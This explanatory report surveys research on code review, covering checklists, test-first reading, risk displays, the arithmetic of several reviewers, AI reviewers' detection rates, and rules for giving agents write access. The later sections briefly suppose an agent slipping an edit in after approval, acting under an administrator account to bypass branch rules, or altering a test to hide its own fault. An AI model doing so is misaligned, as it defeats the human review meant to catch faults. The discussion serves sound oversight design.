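A reviewer can answer a checklist question without applying it to the line that matters. Guided review is meant to prevent this by taking the reviewer through the code step by step. In one experiment, 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India reviewed code without help, with an 18-item checklist, or with a guided version that highlighted one class or method at a time and showed only the questions that applied to it.

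The developers reviewed the same three changes to a text editor that Baum and colleagues had used, but found far fewer defects. They found an average of 12.5% in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% in the large ones, whereas participants in the earlier experiment had found 59% and 35%. Most of the developers seldom reviewed code, and more than half had already worked over eight hours that day. The guided version seemed to help in the small change and the plain checklist in one of the large changes, but neither helped consistently. The developers found so few defects that the experiment can hardly show which aid is better.

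*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that checklists help in complex reviews but may lower performance in simpler ones, and that no review strategy is best in every situation. Experienced reviewers may have little use for a fixed procedure. Wurzel Gonçalves observed people whom others had recommended as great reviewers and found that they worked opportunistically, adapting their approach as they came to understand the change.

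A checklist that had reviewers work out what happens at the exact limit of every changed comparison might help them catch the refund edit, but only if they knew the shop's policy.

In the experiment with 70 developers, the plain checklist added little time, but the guided version added about half an hour to the session. This experiment and the one on security both took place online and used unfamiliar code, so neither tested developers on their everyday reviews.

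### Reading the tests first

Some programmers recommend reading a change's tests before its production code, because tests show what the code is supposed to do. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) tested this advice in *Test-Driven Code Review*, recruiting 93 developers and analysing reviews by 92 of them. Participants reviewed one or two changes to the same arcade game that di Biase and colleagues used. The software showed them the tests first, the production code first, or the production code alone. Those who had both could switch between them freely. The planted bugs included wrong boundary checks, like the one in the refund edit.

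| Average result | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability problems found in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Review time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

People who read the tests first found more than twice the share of test bugs, but fewer maintainability problems in the production code, such as misleading names. The differences in how many production bugs people found are small enough to be chance. People who never saw the tests found about as many production bugs as those who did, so the tests don't seem to have helped anyone understand what the code should do.

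Reading the tests first seems to have moved attention from one part of the change to another, much as file order did in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. That could still help a team worried about tests, because a reviewer who began with them would be more likely to notice one that the author had altered to fit the refund edit. If the diff changed no tests, reading them first would not provide that clue.

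In a separate survey of 103 developers, only 18 said they always or almost always start a review with the tests. Others said that production code matters more, that many tests are too poor to learn from, or that they follow the order in which the tool lists the files. Because reviewers become less careful as they go on, one developer preferred to review the production code first and risk a sloppy review of the tests.

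Starting with the tests took about 45 seconds longer than starting with the production code, a difference that chance could explain. This was another online experiment, and the researchers planted more bugs than real changes usually have.

### Showing reviewers the risk of a change

Reviewers could also use the history of the code to decide which parts of a change to check most carefully. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues built a tool called Gherald that displays this history beside the diff. It gives separate risk scores for the author, the files and the methods in a change. Scores are higher for authors with little experience of the project and for files with many recent bug fixes.

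The researchers first considered a model that predicts which changes are faulty. They tested it on two open-source projects, where only 49% and 30% of the changes it flagged were faulty, and it flagged only 17% and 12% of all the faulty changes. They judged this too inaccurate for code review and chose to show people the history instead.

In the experiment, each participant received three real changes from a Java utility library. Two had defects that the project later fixed, and the third had no known defects. Participants ranked the three changes by risk and then reviewed them. Twenty-six participants had the display, and 22 had only the code.

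| | With the risk display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of changes ranked in the right order | 77% | 53% |
| People who found at least one known defect | 13 of 26 (50%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Average share of known defects found | 30% | 12% |
| Known defects found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 |

Guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order, so people without the display were hardly better than chance at judging which changes were riskier. This makes it plausible that reviewers often focus on the wrong changes.

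The rise from 12% to 30% is encouraging but uncertain. Yu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 106 participants, but they ended up with 48 after excluding 42 of the 90 people who finished, including some who said they had not fully understood the task or the code. Their p-value of 0.03 also came from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the display helps. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would have given about 0.06.

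It is also unclear how much the display would help with a large diff. The researchers left out changes of more than 200 lines or ten files, so they did not test whether it can lead a reviewer to one bad line among hundreds. The display might draw attention to `refund.py` if the refund rules had often gone wrong before. But if a senior developer made the edit in a file with a clean history, the display would make the edit look safe, and a reviewer might read it less carefully.

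Participants spent an average of 18 minutes on the three reviews and 4 minutes on the ranking. There was no sign that the display slowed reviewers down. Those who had it found more defects per hour, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. None of the participants were reviewing code for their own project, and the result is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat the scores after a year of daily use.

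### The arithmetic of several reviewers

Suppose each reviewer has a 36% chance of finding a defect, as in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues when the corner case was in the last file. A reviewer misses it with probability 0.64. If a second reviewer's chance doesn't depend on the first, both miss it with probability 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, so at least one finds it with probability 0.59. For n reviewers with the same chance p, the formula is:

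```text
chance that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Three reviewers would find the defect 74% of the time. Adding reviewers helps much less with a defect that hardly anyone notices. If each reviewer has a 3% chance of finding it, as with the password in the error log, two reviewers have a 6% chance, and a team would need 23 reviewers to reach 50%.

These figures assume that reviewers succeed or fail independently. Colleagues often don't, because they share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose, for example, that in half of all teams everyone knows the refund policy and each member has a 70% chance of finding the refund edit. In the other half, nobody knows the policy and each member has a 2% chance. The average is still 36%, but extra reviewers now add much less to the chance that someone finds the edit.

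| Reviewers | Chance of finding the defect if they are independent | Chance if half of the teams don't know the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 59% | 47% |
| 3 | 74% | 52% |
| 4 | 83% | 53% |

A third reviewer adds little in teams that know the policy, because two people will usually find the edit. A third is also unlikely to help in teams that don't know the policy, since that person won't know it either.

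People from different teams can share blind spots too. Rahman and colleagues describe an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study in which developers judging unfamiliar code relied on familiar patterns and recent experience. A fault that looks like ordinary code may therefore get past every reviewer. Reviewers who read the files in the same order are also likely to tire at the same point.

People may also read less carefully when they know someone else is checking. If this lowered each reviewer's chance of finding the defect from 36% to 20%, two reviewers would find it 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time, as often as one careful reviewer. The evidence that code reviewers do this is indirect. In the 2022 security experiment, three people who missed the MD5 problem said finding it was not their responsibility.

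### Eighty-eight inspections at Lucent

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues tested the effect of varying the number of reviewers on a commercial project. Developers at Lucent Technologies were building a compiler for software that runs telephone switches. Over 18 months, they carried out 88 inspections of new code, in units of about 300 lines. For each inspection, the researchers randomly set the number of reviewers at one, two or four, and drew them mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Each reviewer read the code alone, then met with the author and any other reviewers. Some units had a second inspection by different people.

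The researchers could not know how many defects the code contained, so they compared the number of true defects found per thousand lines. That measure was misleading in the Cisco study of review size, but it is much less likely to mislead here because the number of reviewers was assigned at random.

According to the abstract, none of the variations significantly influenced how well the teams detected defects, but in the detailed results, inspections by one person found significantly fewer defects than those by two or four. The researchers stopped using single reviewers partway through to protect the project. Only seven inspections had a single reviewer and no second session, so we can't tell how large the difference was. Most of those seven took place early in the project, when inspections generally found more defects, so the timing doesn't explain the poor result.

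Teams of two and teams of four reviewers found about the same number of defects. This comparison is also noisy and could have missed an advantage for the larger teams. Teams of two did 26 inspections and teams of four did 13, and they typically found only three or four true defects per unit.

Shared blind spots don't seem to be the whole explanation. If four people had kept finding the same easy defects, their individual lists would have overlapped, but in the typical inspection no true defect appeared on more than one list. The larger teams discarded more of their members' suspicions at the meeting, and Porter and colleagues suggest that some of these may have been real defects. In a browser-based review, each reviewer's comments go directly to the author, so four people might do better today than they did at Lucent. But a browser-based review has no meeting, and about 30% of the defects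 in these inspections first came up at the meeting.

Porter and colleagues also tested whether splitting reviewers into separate teams helps, and found no clear benefit. Two people inspecting the code in separate sessions found about as many defects as two people in one session, and two pairs found about as many as a team of four. The researchers concluded that better ways of finding defects would matter more than reorganising the people.

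The two ideas can be combined by giving the second reviewer a different task. In the 2022 security experiment, telling reviewers to look for security problems raised detection of the password in the error log from 3% to 46%. If reviewers' chances of finding it were independent, two uninstructed reviewers would find it about 6% of the time, while one uninstructed reviewer and one looking for security problems would find it about 48% of the time. Inspection methods that assign each reviewer a particular kind of defect have existed since the 1980s, but Porter and colleagues noted that supporters of these methods had not shown by experiment that they work better. The approach also depends on someone thinking of the right task, since a reviewer looking for security problems has no particular reason to question a refund period.

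Lucent inspections with four reviewers took significantly more working time than those with two, and the typical inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines. Larger teams did not take longer to hold their meeting, which usually came about ten working days after the author's request. The wait doubled to 20 days only when two pairs inspected the code in turn and the author had to fix the defects the first pair found before the second pair started. These figures come from professionals working on a real product, but from a single project where few of the reviewers had much experience with the programming language.

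## Do AI reviewers find what people miss?

AI reviewers find many of the bugs that people miss. In one benchmark, the best one identified 64% of the bugs that had escaped human review and missed 20% of those that people had caught. But a person given the AI's comments doesn't reliably find everything that either would find alone. In an early experiment, developers who started from an AI review found no more of the planted problems than developers who worked alone.

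### How an AI reviewer works

A modern AI reviewer is a language model running in a loop. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file or search for a word, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model then outputs its next command. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the model starts with the diff, the pull request's title and description, and a copy of the repository with its earlier history, so it can read far more than the diff. Given the refund edit, it could search the repository for "refund" and find a help page that promises thirty days, but it could not find a promise that exists only in a contract stored elsewhere.

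AI reviewers can usually run the code too, but they rarely do. Across ten models, 75% of the steps were reading and searching, and 8% were running code. Running the code can reveal problems. In one review of a video downloader, Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, fetched about 25 archived web pages, tried the new code on them, and found that it worked for only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

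*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes a system at Airbnb that has fewer tools. It can read files, list folders and search file names, but it cannot run anything.

An AI reviewer normally produces a list of findings, each with a location and an explanation, often ranked by severity. A team can post these as comments, or ask for a pass or fail verdict and block any change that fails.

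### Bugs that escaped human review

Human reviewers pointed out half of the 1,000 bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and the code's authors fixed them before the merge. The researchers found the other half by using the SZZ algorithm to trace later bug fixes back to earlier pull requests. A language model then discarded cases where the pull request had probably not caused the bug. SZZ can't trace fixes that only add lines, so this half leaves out bugs fixed that way.

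The table shows how often each model identified the bug in its five highest-ranked comments. The GPT models are from OpenAI.

| Model | Bugs that people had caught | Bugs that had escaped review | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |

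All four models did worse on the bugs that people had missed, so bugs that are hard for people to find tend to be hard for AI reviewers too, though the overlap is far from complete. The best detection rate, averaged over both halves, rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, about five months later.

Yang and colleagues report that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure depends on the benchmark's design, because it counts all 500 bugs that people had caught plus 64.2% of the other 500. It would be lower for a project whose reviewers catch fewer bugs. It also holds only if people keep reviewing as carefully once an AI reviewer is checking the same code.

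Detection was up to 25.5% lower on 800 further tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those repositories were visible from the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and Yang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the drop in detection to this difference. Another possible reason is that the models had seen some of the open-source projects, and perhaps the bug fixes, during training.

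AI reviewers rarely miss a bug because they skipped the file, as a tired person might. In 95.6% of reviews by the six strongest models, the model inspected the file that contained the bug. It reported something about that file in 80.2% of reviews and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. Most failures therefore came after the model had opened the file, when it had to recognise what was wrong. Larger diffs still lowered detection, as they do for people. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff as for those that required other knowledge.

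Some AI reviews failed because the model relied on the author's description of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition did something different from what the author described in both a code comment and the pull request, and every model approved it. A confident description could therefore hide a small unwanted edit from an AI reviewer as easily as from a person.

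The benchmark does not measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and the researchers checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. The others could have described real problems, trivial ones or problems that did not exist.

### Vulnerabilities that reached production at Airbnb

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested AI reviewers on vulnerabilities that had reached Airbnb's live systems, so they had got past whatever review the code received. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers had reported the vulnerabilities, and programmers had since fixed them. An AI tool proposed which pull request had introduced each one, and one author checked the proposals by hand, leaving 40 pull requests.

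In a second test, the AI reviewers searched a copy of the repository from just before each fix. A language model had confirmed that it could detect 49 vulnerabilities in the code before the fix but not after it.

| Model | Found in the pull request that introduced it | Found in the repository before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

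With so few cases, most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on pull requests remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.5 also judged all the answers, including its own, which might have favoured it.

On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported no findings. Most of these were small diffs, such as a one-line change to a parameter or a setting. The model did better in the repository test, where the instructions listed files to audit and asked for a systematic search. Short diffs help on average, as Yang and colleagues found, but some, like the refund edit, can look too harmless to investigate.

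Instructions probably explain part of the low rates. For pull requests, Airbnb told the model to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, which in signal detection terms raises the threshold for reporting. But caution doesn't explain every miss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed one piece of code that let anyone trigger a privileged operation, but described it as an unconventional way to write the program.

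This study doesn't measure false alarms either, because a finding that matches no known report may be a real vulnerability that nobody has discovered.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Researchers need correct changes as well as faulty ones to measure both kinds of error. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. The researchers initially counted a patch as wrong if it failed a stricter set of tests derived from the official fix. They rechecked every label after the reviews were in and changed 11, leaving 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

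Each model could read the repository and write and run tests. It then had to accept or reject the patch. The researchers varied each model's effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 26 (47%) | 25 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
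| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 (65%) | 33 (60%) | 27 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 (78%) | 35 (64%) | 28 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |

Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort rejected 55% of the wrong patches and 6% of the correct ones. In signal detection terms, its d′ was about 1.7 and its c about 0.7, meaning it distinguished good patches from bad ones fairly well but needed strong evidence to reject one. If one patch in six is wrong, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, merging only the patches it accepted would raise the share of merged patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

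In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect in its comments but accepted the patch anyway. The models had instructions to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. A team that reads the comments will therefore learn about some defects it would miss by relying on the verdict alone.

The models may also have been right to accept some of these patches, because the stricter tests can require behaviour that the original request never mentioned. The request clearly required what the failing test checked for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. For 32 others, it did not require it. Excluding those 32, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 8 of 23 (35%). But Claude Opus 5.5 itself judged what each request required. Claude models also decided which comments described the defect, and no person validated those decisions.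 Two of the three authors work for a company whose software uses AI reviews to decide whether code can go through, though the results are unfavourable to that use.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often reject correct code, judging that it doesn't meet its requirements. The Django study's low rate of false alarms may depend on its newer models and its instruction to ignore minor problems, so other AI reviewers may not have the same rate.

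### What happens when a person reads the AI's comments

The clearest experiment on this is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4, a much older model than today's. Twenty-nine developers reviewed small Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems in them, from wrong calculations to duplicated code and misleading documentation. Developers started some reviews from scratch, some from GPT-4's comments, and some from a review that was presented as automatic and described every planted problem.

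| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of planted problems reported | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on by all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's review did not help developers find more of the planted problems. It led them to report more issues, but two independent developers rated GPT-4's additional issues as less severe than the planted ones. One planted bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

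GPT-4's comments already covered 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added little of their own. If they had searched as well as they did alone, and their misses had been unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have reported about 71%. Part of the shortfall may be because developers and GPT-4 find the same easy problems. But GPT-4's comments also changed where developers looked. Those who started from its review mostly commented on the places it had flagged, while those working alone covered more varied parts of the code.

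That result is worrying for a small edit in a large diff. If the AI reviewer comments on the email file but not the refund file, it could draw the person's attention away from the faulty line. Spadini and colleagues found no such harm when the earlier comment came from another person, but their reviewers saw a comment about one kind of bug instead of a long list that looked like a complete review.

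The experiment was small, and its data are compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds that a developer reports a planted problem. Participants also reviewed whole programs instead of diffs. If an AI reviewer found 80% of the problems instead of 42%, developers who started from its comments would probably report more problems in total, as the third condition suggests. To find the remaining 20%, people would still have to search where the AI reviewer had not commented.

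Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the person has submitted their own. This would keep the two searches separate but duplicate some work. It may not add much time overall, because even the review that listed every planted problem saved developers no time. They had to read each comment and check it against the code.

A newer experiment shows how readily people follow an AI reviewer's advice, but not whether they follow bad advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) recruited 34 people with programming experience, eight of them students. Participants decided whether to accept each of nine Python changes, all shorter than 55 lines, after seeing a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared.

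Participants agreed with 67% of the recommendations when they saw only "accept" or "reject", and with 89% when the model also listed its reasons. Agreement was 77% when the explanations were more detailed and attached to particular lines, though the drop from 89% was not statistically significant after correction. People may have found more to dispute once they could compare the reasoning with the code. All the recommendations matched the project's own decisions, so agreeing was never a mistake by that standard. To measure overreliance, researchers would have to include some wrong recommendations and count how many people accept them.

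### Why adoption is not accuracy

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied how often programmers act on AI comments, using 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. They looked at suggestions that contained replacement code. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the same line to something closer to the suggestion than to the original, and that change survived until the pull request was merged.

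| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with replacement code | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Approximate number adopted | 14,500 | 14,600 |
| Adopted, among suggestions about defects | 53.7% of 616 | 16.7% of 33,019 |

Programmers can leave a correct AI suggestion unadopted for many reasons, so the 16.6% adoption rate doesn't measure how many suggestions were right. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code. In another 24.0%, the programmer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer may have found a real defect even though its suggestion counted as unadopted. Others were unnecessary, a matter of taste or left for later. These percentages may not hold for suggestions that nobody answered, and more than 85% of the conversations that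 an AI reviewer started on human-written code ended with its first comment.

Adoption rates can also overstate accuracy, because a programmer may accept a harmless change to end the discussion or accept a wrong one without noticing the error. Like counts of review comments, adoption rates don't measure how many defects a reviewer missed.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because human reviewers offered replacement code in only 21% of the conversations they started, while AI reviewers did so in 57%. A person may write out a fix only when sure of it, and may know that the author will agree. AI reviewers had a lower adoption rate but made more than three times as many suggestions, so about as many of theirs were adopted. Code authors did not adopt about 73,000 of the AI suggestions, each of which someone may have had to read.

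The 11.8% increase in rounds when people reviewed agents' code amounts to only about 0.2 rounds, since the average for human-written code was 1.76. Some of the increase came from agents replying to reviewers, not always helpfully. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said it couldn't. The extra rounds are therefore weak evidence that people examined the code more closely.

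### When similar models write and review

An AI reviewer's average detection rate can overstate how many defects it will catch in code written by the same model or a similar one. A reviewer that shares the writing model's weaknesses is likely to miss the same defects that model missed while writing. Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of defects in general but only 40% of those made by its own model. A team using the general figure for that model's code would expect 30 of every 100 defects to get through, but 60 would.

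AI agents that review agent-written code often seem to be reviewing their own work. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent did such a review, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code.

There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking at random from the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

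A second review by the same model can still add findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports a 52.2% overlap between two reviews by one model, calculated as the number of findings in both reviews divided by the number in at least one. If the two reviews are equally long, about 31% of the findings in each are absent from the other. These differences come from chance variation between runs, so a second review cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

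Zietsman (2026) ran small experiments to test how AI reviewers perform without that knowledge. In the first, Claude reviewed five short functions with textbook mistakes, including an off-by-one error, and found all of them every time. A later experiment used mistakes that break specialised rules, such as how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. Four AI reviewers each examined every function five times without being told the rule.

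| Rule that the code breaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

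Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 come from different companies, but both found the same three mistakes, so together they found 60%, no more than either did alone. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found 84% on average (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). Adding Google's Gemini raised the share found from 60% to 80%. In the fuel example, Claude missed the mistake and stated the wrong values as the official rule in all five reviews.

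Zietsman planted these mistakes and chose rules that models might not know, so the experiment exaggerates how often this happens. It also tests whether reviewers have the same gaps, not whether they overlook mistakes their own model would make when writing code. Zietsman found no earlier study that measured this directly. The results suggest that catching the refund edit depends largely on whether the thirty-day rule is written somewhere the reviewer can read it. If it is, the edit is a textbook off-by-one error, but otherwise a second or third model won't know the shop's policy either.

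On ordinary bugs, mixing models had no clear advantage over repeating one model. Yang and colleagues combined three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the share of escaped bugs found from 49.0% to 53.6%. Combining one review each from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 52.8%. Both methods cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings raised detection to 54.0% and cost slightly less than its normal review.

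## What does this mean for giving an agent write access?

An agent that can only propose changes poses little risk, because its code doesn't reach users until someone merges it. The harder decision is whether a person must approve every merge. Requiring approval stops only the faults a reviewer notices, so the decision depends largely on how much harm a missed fault could do and whether the team could undo it.

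### Five levels of access

"Write access" can mean anything from saving an experiment to releasing software to customers. A branch is a parallel version of the code, and most teams release from the main branch.

| Access | What the agent can do | What a reviewer can still stop | What the team can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read code and comment on it | Every change, because a person has to make it | The agent changes no code |
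| Propose a pull request | Submit edits from its own copy of the repository | Every edit | Everything, by closing the request |
| Push to a side branch | Add commits inside the team's repository | Anything bound for the main branch, but not programs that run on each push | Usually everything in the code |
| Merge | Change the main branch | The release, if a person has to start it | The edit, though later code may depend on it |
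| Deploy | Put new code into use | Nothing before it reaches users | The code, but not everything it has done |

An agent that can push only to a side branch may still be able to affect live data, because many projects run their tests after every push, often with passwords for databases and other services. If one of those passwords also opens an online shop's live database, a faulty cleanup script could delete real orders before anyone has read the diff. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses a database incident in which a single failure could reach both the live data and the data needed for recovery. An agent told in its prompt to leave the database alone can still have the access to change it.

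A merge is easy to reverse as long as nobody has used the code. Git keeps the old version, so a programmer can restore `<=` in the refund rule with one new commit. Once the shop has run the faulty rule for three months, the same commit corrects future refunds but doesn't pay the customers the rule turned away. The shop's program logs each refusal, so staff could find most of those customers. A password written to an error log is worse, because correcting the program doesn't help if someone has already read the log.

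Some teams deploy automatically after every merge. On those teams, anyone who can merge can also deploy, and the pull request is the last point at which a reviewer can stop a fault.

### Rules that the platform enforces

On GitHub, an administrator can require that changes to the main branch go through a pull request, get a set number of approvals, and pass the tests. Administrators can bypass these rules unless they remove that exception, so an agent working under an administrator's account might bypass them too.

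A file called CODEOWNERS assigns people or teams to particular files. If the branch rules require their review, a pull request that changes `orders/refund.py` needs approval from one of that file's owners, regardless of the pull request's description. This would help with the refund edit, because someone who probably knows the policy would have to review it. But it doesn't direct the owner to the altered line, and an owner who thinks the request is about emails could still approve it. It also works only for files that the team thought to list.

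Reviewers approve one version of a change, but an agent may push another afterwards. GitHub keeps the old approval unless the team has chosen to dismiss approvals when new commits change the diff. Without that setting, an agent could add the refund edit while repairing a failed test, and the change could merge under the earlier approval. If the team turns the setting on, a person has to approve again after each push. An agent that pushes ten small repairs could then generate ten requests for approval, and reviewers might soon stop rereading the diff.

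GitHub also prevents authors from approving their own pull requests, but the effect depends on which account the agent uses. If the agent works under a developer's account, the developer counts as the author and a colleague has to approve. If it has its own account, the developer who assigned the task may be able to approve the result alone. When GitHub launched its own coding agent in 2025, it didn't let the person who assigned the task provide the required approval.

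Agarwal and colleagues found that, in public GitHub projects, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only reviewer of 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. The invoking developer's review may be careful, but it isn't independent. For example, a developer who wrongly told the agent that refunds end before the thirtieth day will see nothing wrong with `<`.

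Some tools now let an AI system approve code changes, including Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), one of its agents repairs failed checks and answers review comments but cannot approve or merge changes. Another, Claude Approvals, can approve changes that fit a policy the team has written. If the team also turns on GitHub's automatic merging, a change can enter the main branch without a person touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

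The policy takes effect only from a file on the repository's default branch, so a pull request should not be able to loosen the rules for itself, provided that a person has to approve changes to that file. Spargo reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that teams can also decide whether a change's author counts towards the required human approvals. If a team requires one approval and counts the author, the only person involved may be the one who asked for the change.

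### How many faults get through?

A simple formula shows how the number of changes, their quality and the checks on them combine:

```text
faults passing = N × f × (1 − d) × (1 − t)
```

N is the number of diffs, and f is the share that contain a fault, assuming at most one fault per diff. Reviewers find a share d of the faults, and tests catch a share t. The values below are illustrative, except the detection rates of 0.36 for a large change and 0.76 for a small one, which come from an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers looked for swapped arguments.

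| Situation | N | f | d | t | Faults passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection as in the large change | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Detection as in the small change | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Twice as many diffs, same detection | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Twice as many diffs, hurried reviewers | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| More faults in the code | 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

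The fault rate in the last row is 75% higher than in the others. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports a 75% increase in logic and correctness problems, from a study of 470 open-source pull requests, 320 of them written with AI. CodeRabbit, the company behind the study, sells AI code review, and its count may include problems too minor to matter here.

If the number of diffs doubles, reviewers have to raise detection from 76% to 88% to keep the number of missed faults at 2.4. Some organisations face much larger increases. Changes to Anthropic's shared repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. With twelve times as many diffs, detection would have to reach 98%, and no experiment on human review suggests that this is possible.

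Careful reading also takes a lot of time. Participants in the experiment by Baum and colleagues took about 24 minutes to review the 490-line change, so 1,000 such reviews would take 400 hours. At the slower pace of the small review, they would take about 2,200 hours. If slower reading raised detection from 36% to 76%, which nobody has tested, the team would need about 1,800 extra hours to stop four more faults, or 450 hours for each. That might be worthwhile for software that moves money, but almost certainly not for the wording of a help page.

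The formula also assumes that tests and reviewers catch faults independently. Suppose ten of the twenty faults are easy to catch and ten are hard. Tests catch nine of the easy ones and one of the hard ones, while reviewers find 66% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones. Tests still catch 50% overall and reviewers 36%, but 8.8 faults get through instead of 6.4, because both checks mostly catch the easy ones. If reviewers instead found 66% of the hard faults and 6% of the easy ones, only 4.0 would get through. A team therefore gains more from reviewers who check what its tests don't cover than from those who repeat the tests' work.

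An agent can also lower t for the very fault it introduces, by changing the refund test along with the rule.

### What companies do now

Google still has people review code that AI generates, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. AI's share of new code there rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that parts of its AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that, by Google's figures, this involvement meant people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

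The 88% doesn't measure how many changes people reviewed. A developer can steer a change by telling an agent what to build, without reading the result, and someone may well have reviewed the other 12% before merging them.

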